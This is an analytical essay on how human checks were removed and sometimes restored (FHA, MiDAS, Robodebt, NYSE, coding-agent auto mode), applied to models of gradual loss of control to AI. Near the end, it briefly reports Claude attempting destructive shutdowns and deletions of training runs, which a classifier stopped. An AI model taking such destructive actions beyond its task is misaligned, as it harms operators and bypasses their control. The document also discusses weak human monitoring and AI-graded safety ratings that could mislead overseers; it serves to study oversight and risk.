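FHA has twice returned some loans to manual underwriting. HUD's *Mortgagee Letter 2013-05* required it from 1 April 2013 for borrowers with a credit score below 620 and a debt-to-income ratio above 43%. FHA dropped the requirement in August 2016, but announced on 14 March 2019 that some high-risk loans would need manual underwriting again. American Banker's *Lower FICOs, higher DTIs prompt a change in FHA loan underwriting* described the 2019 change as a return to the same two thresholds.

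In its announcement, FHA (2019) explained that the loans it insured had become riskier. The average credit score had fallen to 670, the lowest since 2008. Almost a quarter of home buyers with FHA loans had debt-to-income ratios above 50%, the highest share since 2000. FHA thought dropping the 2013 requirement had contributed to the added risk. It may be right, but the announcement doesn't separate that effect from changes in who was applying or in house prices.

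The new policy applied from 18 March, four days after the announcement. FHA could act that quickly because every "refer" since 1998 had required manual underwriting, so lenders still had staff who knew how to do it. Airlines that wanted to bring back flight engineers, by contrast, would have needed different cockpits.

It is less clear whether those underwriters would give the borrowers a real second look. *Higher-Risk Loans in Peril Under FHA's Revised Policy* (Inside Mortgage Finance, 2019) reported that, according to analysts, many of the loans sent for manual underwriting would probably never get FHA insurance. If so, FHA had partly used human review to insure fewer risky loans, which it could also have done by setting a stricter limit in the software.

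## Benefit systems in Michigan and Australia whose human checks were removed

HUD told lenders in writing that software could replace the FHA underwriter's credit review, and then changed the regulation that required the review. Michigan and Australia didn't change the law before letting software decide that people had to repay benefits, so nobody could tell from the statutes that a human check had ended. Most of what is known about the two systems comes from internal documents later obtained by auditors, courts and a royal commission (a public inquiry that can compel evidence).

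### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, on 1 October 2013. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020) describes how it worked:

1. MiDAS compared benefit records with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If an employer hadn't listed wages by week, MiDAS spread them evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks.
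2. If someone seemed to have earned wages while receiving benefits, MiDAS flagged the case and sent a questionnaire. It asked whether the person had intentionally given false information, and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits.
3. If no answer arrived within 10 days (14 by post), MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud. Three of the eight possible answers to the second question, including "I needed the money", had the same result, even if the person denied any intent.
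4. MiDAS sent out the finding and demanded repayment, 1% interest a month and a penalty. For sums of $500 or more, the penalty was four times the overpayment.
5. If nobody appealed within 30 days, MiDAS began collecting the money, first from tax refunds and then from wages.

Under Michigan law, fraud required intent, which MiDAS could not judge. It also searched six years of claims, so its notices often went to people who no longer received benefits and had little reason to check their accounts. Those who had chosen e-mail got a generic message that didn't mention fraud.

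Khadija Cole's file shows how the sums grew. The agency recorded that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks in 2014, which suggests that the software had averaged her pay. It put the overpayment at $362 a week:

$$13 \times \$362 = \$4{,}706 \qquad 4 \times \$4{,}706 = \$18{,}824 \text{ penalty}$$

Cole later admitted fraud in a bankruptcy settlement, so her case isn't a clear example of a false accusation, though many people were falsely accused.

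### How often the findings were wrong

The 93% error rate usually cited for MiDAS comes from the first part of a review by the agency's own staff, as the Associated Press (2017) reported that January. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results.

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
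|---|---|---|
| Software alone, by January 2017 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Software alone, by August 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator, by August 2017 | 22,589 | 44% |

The second row probably includes the first, in which case the agency reversed about 74% of the automated findings that it reviewed later. A reversal didn't necessarily mean that the person owed nothing. Most people whose findings were reversed had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat. The reviewers also overturned every finding that rested only on an unanswered questionnaire, and some of the people who hadn't answered may have been dishonest.

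The state auditor's February 2016 report found that fraud findings were upheld in only 8% of appeals, according to OPEN MINDS's *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). That is weaker evidence about the system as a whole, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Appeals were also slow. The audit showed a backlog of more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

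The last row of the table is also worrying, because the agency reversed 44% of the cases that an investigator had worked on. Employees could make the fraud finding themselves, but they used the same decision trees as the software, so human involvement in those cases was close to nominal review. The lower reversal rate may mean that investigators caught some mistakes, or only that they received different cases.

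Even the share of findings that the software made alone is uncertain. During the litigation the agency estimated it at 14.8%. Its early review implies about 42%, and its final count implies 64%. The definition of "automated" probably differed between these figures, because an employee might open a case that the software then decided. The court and the agency also give different numbers of people. The court mentions 67,740 individuals, but the agency's final count of reviewed and appealed cases adds up to 67,739, so the court's figure is probably a count of cases. The agency counted 49,910 people in those cases.

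MiDAS's logs of individual cases were more reliable than its users' memories. At each stage, the system recorded either an employee's name or the word "batch", which meant that the software had acted. One employee swore that she had decided the case of a claimant, Hyon Pak, but the log showed that the software had closed it about four hours after an employee opened it. Pak's lawyers could check her statement against the log only because the lawsuit gave them access to it.

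### Who approved MiDAS

The requirement to automate came from the project's tender document, which the consultancy CSG Government Solutions had drafted for the state. The software had to be able to "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention", according to the *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, a 2021 ruling in the same case by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. It also had to issue decisions when people didn't answer the questionnaire.

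CSG had recommended automation partly to change an agency culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they considered it too punitive. The consultants treated this reluctance as a fault to correct, though it had served as a human check. The penalties brought the state nearly $57 million, according to the Detroit Metro Times, but the court cited speed, quality and staff attitudes as the agency's reasons for automating, and did not mention a revenue target.

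Clay Tierney, who ran the agency's technology office, led the project, and the contractor FAST Enterprises built the system. Susan Easton's team drafted the questionnaires and notices, and Easton could not recall anyone discussing whether they gave people due process. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former head of the agency, testified that he had advised against the decision trees for fraud but that his advice "went unheeded". It is unclear whether he advised Steve Arwood, the director before April 2014, or Arwood's successor, Sharon Moffett-Massey. Moffett-Massey had final authority over changes to MiDAS, but she became director six months after its launch.

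State law at the time required the agency to "designate representatives" to examine claims and determine the facts. The judge thought it obvious that MiDAS wasn't a representative. If he was right, the agency used a software specification to end a human role that the statute still required.

The removal of sign-off in Michigan can therefore be traced to a particular document and launch date, but the courts never established, and didn't need to establish, which official approved the rule that silence meant fraud. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, decided in June 2023, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit gave Geskey and Moffett-Massey immunity because no earlier case had clearly made the procedures illegal. The judges expressly left open whether either of them had directed the design of the forms. By then the case concerned four people's claims for damages, and most of the system's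 history no longer affected the outcome.

Wanda Stokes, who oversaw Michigan's unemployment agency from 2016, refused to say whether MiDAS was faulty or the state had misused it, Government Technology reported.

### Restoring the check in Michigan

Moffett-Massey had the automatic fraud findings switched off in August 2015, 22 months after the system launched and four months after claimants sued. Staff had warned her that the system found fraud too often. In September the US Department of Labor told her that an automated system could not make these decisions. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the federal rules.

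The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency restored human decisions quickly because it still had people who could make them. Since then, only trained staff have decided whether someone committed fraud, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

Correcting the old findings took longer. The agency settled the first federal lawsuit in early 2017, finished its review that August and began refunding more than $20.8 million. It kept MiDAS for its other work and was still planning a replacement at the end of 2023 (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed*, 2023).

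### How Robodebt created false debts

In 2015 the Australian government began a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Like MiDAS, it averaged income, but over a much longer period. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave annual income, so the scheme divided the annual figure by the number of fortnights.

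Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the second half and correctly reports no earnings. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
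| Benefit paid | A$0 | A$500 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | No claim | A$50 |

She received the right amount, but the average makes it look as if she was overpaid by A$450 in each of the last 13 fortnights:

$$13 \times (500 - 50) = \text{A\$}5{,}850$$

Averaging is accurate if someone earns the same amount every fortnight. But people who claim benefits for part of a year often claim them because their income has changed, so the method was least reliable for many of the people the scheme targeted.

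### The checks that staff had carried out

Before 2015, staff at Australia's Department of Human Services investigated differences between tax and benefit records. They asked the recipient, and if necessary the employer, for payslips or other evidence of when the person had earned the money. The 2015 pilot largely dropped the inquiries to employers and left recipients to disprove an income figure averaged from tax records, although staff still processed the cases. In 2016 an online system took over most of that processing, and it could calculate a debt from the average if a recipient didn't respond.

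By late 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*. Even a one-hour check of each notice would have taken about 500 full-time staff. The scheme was expected to save about A$1 billion, according to Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, and those savings depended on handling far more cases than staff had managed by hand.

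According to Jones in *Fearful and forceless*, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against 433,000 people, or about A$4,000 each. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims but doesn't explain whom that number includes.

### The Royal Commission's findings

The Royal Commission into Australia's Robodebt scheme, which reported in July 2023, had to find out who set up the scheme, how and why (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2024). Most official reviews check only whether a programme follows the rules. The commission received more than 958,000 government documents and heard 115 witnesses (Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023).

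The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme traced the proposal to the Department of Human Services. According to a summary by the commission, Scott Morrison, the Minister for Social Services, put it forward as a measure in the 2015 budget. Lawyers in his department had advised in late 2014 that averaging income as proposed did not comply with social security law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet left this out. The commission concluded that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask why the legal problem had disappeared from the proposal, a finding he rejected.

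Named people therefore approved Robodebt on a known date, but Cabinet approved it as a plan to save money. Ministers who read the proposal would not have learned that it relied on averaging, so they could hardly have refused that part of it. The human check was lost because of the method and the number of cases that the savings required.

### Later investigations of Robodebt

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, examined the scheme in 2017. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled that investigation, and that another, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled Social Services staff while they were preparing the 2015 Cabinet submission. Anyone relying on the Ombudsman's work in 2017 would have had a false account of a decision made only two years earlier.

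The Royal Commission referred six people to the Anti-Corruption Commission, which declined to pursue them in 2024 because it thought significant new evidence was unlikely, as IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* reported. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the matter and found that an investigation was in the public interest, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. The commission then took evidence from more than 40 witnesses. In March 2026 it found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who had headed Human Services.

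The two commissions had much of the same evidence but judged Morrison differently. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* reports that the second commission attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. The findings are compatible, because a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt. But they show that blame depends on the question an inquiry has to answer, even when the documents establish who proposed and approved a scheme.

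Nobody will be prosecuted on the basis of these findings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) explains that key admissions made to investigators are inadmissible in criminal proceedings and that the remaining evidence was insufficient.

### Restoring the check in Australia

The government used averaging to raise debts from July 2015 to November 2019, more than twice as long as Michigan's automatic findings lasted. It stopped around the time the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

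Australia has no general requirement yet for humans to review automated decisions. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* reports that the Centre for Public Integrity, a research group, has criticised a tool that determines how much home care older people receive. The Centre found that the tool often underestimates their needs and that assessors are not allowed to correct the result. In September 2026 Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, introduced a bill that would make agencies disclose and explain automated decisions and let people ask for a review. That review would come only after the decision, as with the British safeguard for loan applicants.

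## What the cases imply for event-based models of losing control to AI

Michigan and Australia eventually restored the human checks that their software had replaced. Most of the other industries never did.

| Human function | What required it | Dated decision and author | Opening or ratifying | Uptake | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight engineer operates aircraft systems | Federal rule, then union contracts | FAA rule, April 1965 | Opening, narrowly | Over 50 years | None |
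| Specialist executes trades at the NYSE | The exchange's rules and trading system | SEC approval of the Hybrid Market, March 2006 | Opening at the NYSE | Under four months once the switch began | None |
| Pit traders agree Bund trades | LIFFE's trading method | LIFFE's closure of the pit, August 1998 | Ratifying | About eight years | None |
| Loan officer approves consumer credit | Lender's policy | Separate policies at each lender | Both | Decades, from 1958 | Review on request in the UK |
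| Underwriter judges loans for Freddie Mac | The buyer's guidelines | Freddie Mac's launch of Loan Prospector, February 1995 | Opening | Six years to reach about 60% | None |
| Underwriter certifies the credit review on FHA loans | Federal rule | HUD's letter and rule, February to May 1998 | Opening for FHA loans | Unclear | Partial, 2013–2016 and from 2019 |
| Michigan staff decide whether a claimant committed fraud | State statute | The agency's software specification and launch, October 2013 | Opening | Immediate | Yes, August 2015 |
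| Australian staff check when people earned their income | Departmental practice | Cabinet's 2015 budget decision | Opening | About a year | Averaging stopped, November 2019 |

The speed of uptake depended largely on how many organisations had to act. The NYSE and Michigan's agency each ran one system and could change it for everybody. Freddie Mac had to persuade lenders one at a time. By late 1996, 350 lenders had adopted Loan Prospector, but only a fifth of Freddie Mac's loans came through it. AI agents are closer to the NYSE case, because the company that makes an agent can use a software update to change when the agent asks for approval.

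Reversals followed visible harm. In Michigan and Australia, the software made false claims against people who could complain, sue and appear in newspapers. FHA sent some loans back to underwriters when its portfolio became riskier. Elsewhere, the machines worked well enough that few customers wanted the people back, so "none" in the last column mostly means that nobody tried to restore the human role.

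Every row also has an entry in the dated-decisions column, but that proves little, because a removal of sign-off that left no records is very hard to study. A lender like the invented Firm C, where underwriters kept signing files but stopped reading them, would have left no dated decision to record. Real consumer lenders are the closest to that case, and their row is the vaguest. Even for Robodebt, it took a royal commission to establish what Cabinet had been told, and most office software never receives that kind of investigation. The cases show that a change that looks gradual can contain dated decisions, but not how often this happens.

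### The step share

A date is useful to a risk model only if much of the change came soon after it. The step share measures this, with coverage again meaning the share of cases that a person still handles:

$$\text{step share} = \frac{\text{fall in coverage within a chosen window after dated decisions}}{\text{total fall in coverage}}$$

If a single memo ends all review overnight, the step share is 100% even for a one-day window. If people stop reviewing without any decision to stop, the step share is 0% for every window.

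The calculation for Loan Prospector starts at its launch in February 1995, and every loan the system rated counts as one without human review. Those loans made up 20% of Freddie Mac's purchases in 1996, according to American Banker's *Freddie*. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Inside Mortgage Technology* (2003) reported that the share peaked at 62% in 2001 and slipped to 60% in 2002. For flight crews, the assumption is that every large airliner had a third crew member in early 1965 and that none has one now.

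| Measure | Window | Fall within the window | Total fall | Step share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freddie Mac's purchases | 1995–1996 | 20 points | 62 points | 32% |
| Freddie Mac's purchases | 1995–1998 | 36 points | 62 points | 58% |
| Freddie Mac's purchases | 1995–1999 | 50 points | 62 points | 81% |
| Flight crews, by aircraft | 1965–1980 | 24 points | 100 points | 24% |
| Flight crews, by flight hours | 1965–1980 | About 27 points | 100 points | About 27% |
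| Flight crews, by departures | 1965–1980 | 42 points | 100 points | 42% |

An analyst using a two-year window would say that underwriters lost most of this work gradually, while one using a five-year window would attribute most of the loss to Freddie Mac's decision. If Freddie Mac bought about as many loans in 1995 as in 1996, Loan Prospector rated roughly 4% of them in its first year, so a one-year window would give a step share of only about 6%.

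If the decline had been steady over the seven calendar years from 1995 to 2001, 29% of the fall would have come in the first two years, 57% in the first four and 71% in the first five. The actual figures are close to these, so the launch started the decline but did little to concentrate it in a short period. At the NYSE, by contrast, automatic execution took five years to reach 11% of volume, and then up to 89% of volume switched within four months, which is much closer to the kind of change an event tree requires.

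Another weakness of the step share is that it measures timing rather than cause. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025), in *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom*, describe how training costs and poor fit with lenders' other software slowed adoption before the refinancing boom. Under the formula, the later surge counts as an effect of Freddie Mac's 1995 launch, although the boom contributed a good deal to the surge. An analyst can also raise the step share by listing more decisions. If the 1981 task force is counted as a second decision on flight crews, with a forty-year window, almost the whole decline becomes a "step".

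The total fall is also unknown while a change is under way. Freddie Mac once predicted that Loan Prospector's share would settle at 80–85%, according to Johnson and Tzur-Ilan. An analyst who believed that in 1998 would have put the step share at about 44%, not 58%. Nobody knows what the final level of human review will be for AI, so the step share can be calculated for past automation but not yet for AI.

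### Hindsight

People at the time often couldn't tell which document mattered, though it is easy to tell in hindsight. The NYSE's liquidity quote and Frankfurt's fee schedule are two examples.

Even the people who make a decision can misjudge what will follow. American Banker reported that in 1996 Freddie Mac expected Loan Prospector to handle half of its volume the next year. It reached half in 1999, two years late, even though Freddie Mac had designed the system, set its price and could see every loan that went through it. Someone modelling the loss of human control over AI would have much less information.

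A fairer test of event-based models would be to ask analysts to name the important decisions in advance, then check how human sign-off on those decisions changed. A list of dates for past automation is weak evidence that anyone could have drawn it up beforehand.

### Gradual disempowerment and accumulative risk

The argument for gradual disempowerment is compatible with people making decisions. Kulveit and colleagues start by explaining why economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well today. People steer these institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the institutions also depend on people. Pay for human work makes up about 60% of US GDP and consumer spending about 70%, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials.

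If AI did most of that work, institutions would have less reason to look after people. People would also be less able to steer institutions deliberately, because a strike has no force if the employer doesn't need the strikers. Problems in one institution could also spread to others. For example, companies that profit from replacing people could spend some of the profit lobbying against rules that protect those people. Kulveit and colleagues think this could leave humans permanently unable to command resources or influence outcomes, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

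Two of the historical cases show the same mechanism, though on a far smaller scale than Kulveit and colleagues have in mind. The pilots' union kept a third person in some 737 cockpits for more than a decade because the airlines still needed its members to fly. The NYSE's floor traders had lost that kind of leverage by 2006. Kulveit and colleagues also stress that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to other work, so the fact that past automation did not disempower humanity is only weak evidence against their argument.

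Much depends on whether companies that maintain strict human oversight fall behind those that hand over control, as Kulveit and colleagues expect. The NYSE's history supports this, but only for the period after the SEC stopped protecting manual quotes, so governments can hold off this kind of pressure for a long time if they choose. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the same economic pressure will also affect governments, which is possible but harder to test on past cases.

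*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) makes a related distinction between two views of existential risk, defined here as human extinction or an unrecoverable loss of humanity's potential. On the decisive view, it comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system turning the world's resources to its own goal. On the accumulative view, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh's example is a fictional 2040 in which manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and mass unemployment make one another worse.

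Accumulative risk still has an event at the end, so an event tree can include it, but the trigger explains very little. In simplified form:

$$P(\text{collapse}) = P(\text{trigger}) \times P(\text{collapse} \mid \text{trigger, state of society})$$

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a serious shock each year. In a resilient society, only one shock in a hundred leads to collapse, so the annual risk of collapse is 0.1%. If resilience declines until one shock in five leads to collapse, the risk rises to 2%, even though shocks are no more common. A model focused on the causes of shocks would miss this twentyfold increase.

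The Flash Crash of 2010 is a rough analogy, because the investor whose sale contributed to it had earlier made a sale of similar size without such a collapse. The two sales differed in other ways, but the size of the order alone doesn't explain the crash.

Gradual disempowerment doesn't need a trigger. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) represent it as a chain in which people transfer important decisions to AI, lose meaningful influence and then lose any realistic means of getting it back. They argue that each link needs its own evidence and that delegation alone doesn't show that the rest will follow. By that standard, past automation provides a lot of evidence about how organisations transfer authority and some about whether they can take it back, but none about permanent loss across a whole civilisation.

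### Permission, uptake and failure to reverse

A model of one human role can use a similar chain:

$$L(t) = p \times u(t) \times (1 - r)$$

*L(t)* is the expected share of cases that go ahead without a person in year *t*. It equals *p* × *u(t)* × (1 − *r*), where *p* is the probability that someone with authority permits the change, *u(t)* is the share of cases that machines handle by year *t* if it is permitted, and *r* is the probability that somebody restores the human check by then. With *p* = 0.5, *u* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.2, *L* is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24.

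Permission and reversal are discrete events. Uptake is gradual, but an analyst can turn it into events by fixing thresholds in advance, such as the first year in which software rates at least half of the mortgages Freddie Mac buys. That threshold is arbitrary, but people who disagree about the risk could still agree on whether software had reached it.

Many roles can be automated without anyone's permission. No law requires a person to write songs, choose what news to read or pick a supplier, and no exchange had to repeal a general rule before high-frequency traders let programs generate their orders. For these roles *p* is already 1, so only uptake and reversal need modelling. The historical cases are therefore a better guide to banks, airlines and government offices than to culture, where Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to lose influence.

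The terms also affect one another. Fast uptake can leave less time to notice a mistake while people who know the old job are still around. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a scandal brings back the human check, but only while the organisation still has trained staff. If they all leave within a year, the chance that nobody restores the check is 90%. If they leave after fifteen years, it is much lower:

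$$0.9^{15} \approx 0.21$$

Flight engineers disappeared over half a century and nobody brought them back, while Michigan reversed an overnight change within two years. The annual chance of a reversal depends on how much visible harm the machine does, but trained staff also mattered in Michigan and at FHA's lenders.

Scale can also make it harder to return to human sign-off. Loan Prospector evaluated 9.5 million loans in 2003, according to *Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector Service Reviews 9.5 Million Mortgage Loans In 2003* (2004), a notice from ALTA, the title insurers' trade association. That is about 38,000 every working day, roughly as many as it evaluated in all of 1995. *Automated Underwriting*, a study of lending to lower-income households, called such systems a permanent fixture after almost ten years of their use.

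Kulveit and colleagues also describe how people and companies may stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect machines to take it over. The ability to return to human work could then disappear before the machines are widely used. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) goes further and argues that institutions which keep bypassing human judgement eventually can't afford to rebuild it. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity passes the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with some common safeguards. The mechanism is plausible, but these figures come from the model's assumptions, not from observing any institution, so they are poor evidence about timing.

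### Four approvals under shared pressure

A large organisation usually has more than one human check. Suppose an AI agent can change a company's production systems only with separate approvals from an engineer, a code reviewer, a security officer and a manager. The company removes each approval within ten years with probability 0.5. If the four decisions are independent, the chance that all four go is:

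$$0.5^4 \approx 0.06$$

Now suppose that all four depend on how hard the company's competitors push it. Half the time the pressure is high and the company removes each approval with probability 0.9. The rest of the time the pressure is low and the probability is 0.1. Each approval still has an overall chance of 0.5, but the chance of losing all four is more than five times higher:

$$0.5 \times 0.9^4 + 0.5 \times 0.1^4 \approx 0.33$$

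| Approvals removed | Independent | Shared pressure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 33% |
| One | 25% | 15% |
| Two | 38% | 5% |
| Three | 25% | 15% |
| All four | 6% | 33% |

In both versions the company removes two approvals on average. A forecaster could therefore be right about each approval's chance of being removed and still badly underestimate the chance of losing them all. Adding approvals also helps much less under shared pressure. With ten approvals, the chance of losing them all falls to about 0.1% if they are independent, but only to 17% if they share the pressure.

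If the same pressure affects all of the company's decisions about approvals, learning that it has dropped one raises the chance that it will drop any other particular one from 50% to 82%, because the first removal suggests that the pressure is high. If the decisions were independent, the chance would stay at 50%.

The numbers are invented, but shared causes are easy to find in the historical cases. Each trader who left LIFFE's Bund pit gave the others a reason to leave. American lenders face the same competitors and now also use the same software. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan estimate that in 2023, lenders used Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's system or FHA's scorecard to underwrite over 80% of home-purchase loans to owner-occupiers of single-family homes. With so few systems in use, it would make no sense to count the underwriters at thousands of lenders as separate safeguards.

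Airlines are a partial counterexample. They all wanted lower costs, but arbitrators and unions made some of them fly the same 737 with larger crews than others. A scandal over one removal could also make the next less likely. The effect of shared pressure therefore needs to be estimated for each industry. Setting it to zero is also an estimate, and the historical cases give little support for doing so.

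### Approval of coding agents' actions

Coding agents are useful for comparing this model with current practice because their makers can count approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains that Claude Code originally required approval by default for file changes and shell commands. Only the product's settings imposed this requirement, and users could turn it off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the share of AI agent sessions without any approvals rose from about 20% among newer users to over 40% among people who had reached 750 sessions. The study describes the shift as gradual and attributes it to growing trust. Trust probably explains part of it, but people who dislike handing over control may also be more likely to stop using the agent before 750 sessions, which would raise the share among those who remain.

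The experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they were still supervising the agent, only differently. That is reasonable, but this kind of supervision requires the user to pay attention. The longest turns, roughly one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and probably few users watched them from start to finish.

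Use of Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, which includes many other companies' agents, looks more reassuring. About 73% of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on the most complex ones. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic's researchers couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand for privacy reasons.

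Anthropic's shift away from human approval can also be dated. Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier screens each action, as a preview on 24 March 2026 and made it available to all Claude Code users on 10 July. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August, and on 22 October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. The company went from offering an alternative to human approval to making it standard in seven months, a pace much closer to the NYSE's than to the airlines'.

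The August decision can't account for all of the decline. Prompts were already off in a quarter of interactive sessions, so by that measure the decision could have removed at most three-quarters of the coverage. The share of command-line users with a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt was also growing by about a percentage point a week, and would have reached 55–60% by mid-August if the trend had continued. In hindsight, 14 August will still look like the date approval ended.

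### How much the approvals were worth

Anthropic couldn't tell from the low rejection rate for Claude Code's permission requests whether users were reading them, so it had a vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Each tester saw one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary request.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
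| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Using both checks would have caught 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone. The testers also got worse as a session went on, blocking about 17% early and only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is strong evidence that their review was nominal. It is better evidence than most of the historical cases offer, because nobody tested underwriters, for example, by planting bad loans among the applications they reviewed.

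The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to remove the requests. The experiment compared the classifier with people who had to answer every request. A person who saw only the few requests that the classifier flagged as doubtful might stay alert and catch much more, but the published results don't cover this.

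Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

Companies have a clear reason to give up step-by-step approval. Vorwerck (2026) writes in *Running auto mode in production* that it becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. At business customers that had adopted auto mode, its users completed about 25% more code changes, by Anthropic's count, though enthusiastic programmers may have adopted it first. Anthropic staff said at a developers' conference in the summer of 2026 that almost everyone at the company used it. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar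 mode. Two competitors have thus removed the same approval for the same reason, which is consistent with the shared-pressure calculation.

At Adobe and the self-driving car company Nuro, agents work in auto mode, but engineers still review the finished changes. The share of work that people review can therefore be close to zero when measured in commands and close to 100% when measured in code changes. But reviewing finished code doesn't help with commands that do immediate damage. In one session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand machines' worth of workloads and queued deletions that would have destroyed training runs in progress. The classifier stopped it before there was any finished code for an engineer to review.

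Manual approval is technically easy to restore. A user can switch modes with a keystroke, and Claude Code goes back to asking for approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. But after a long run of requests, manual approval caught about one dangerous command in twenty. In a risk model, *r* should therefore be the probability that someone restores a check that works, which is lower than the probability that someone restores the approval prompt.

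### When software also advises the decider

In all the historical cases, people decided to let a machine take over. The FAA's officials, the NYSE's managers and HUD's staff could have decided otherwise, even if some had little practical choice. AI could also take over part of this decision-making by gathering the evidence, drafting the policy and recommending what to automate next.

The evidence on coding agents shows early signs of this. People at Anthropic chose the new default, but models graded the flagged sessions and classified the actions in the February study. If a model consistently missed some kind of harm, the people relying on its ratings would think the agent was safer than it was. They might then approve more automation and see no reason to reverse it.

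An event tree would usually have one branch for permission and another for reversal. Suppose each of these safeguards fails with probability 0.5. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail 25% of the time. If the same faulty advice causes both failures, both fail 50% of the time, and the second safeguard adds nothing. Keeping human sign-off wouldn't necessarily help. Robodebt needed Cabinet approval, and the proposal Cabinet received left out the legal problem.
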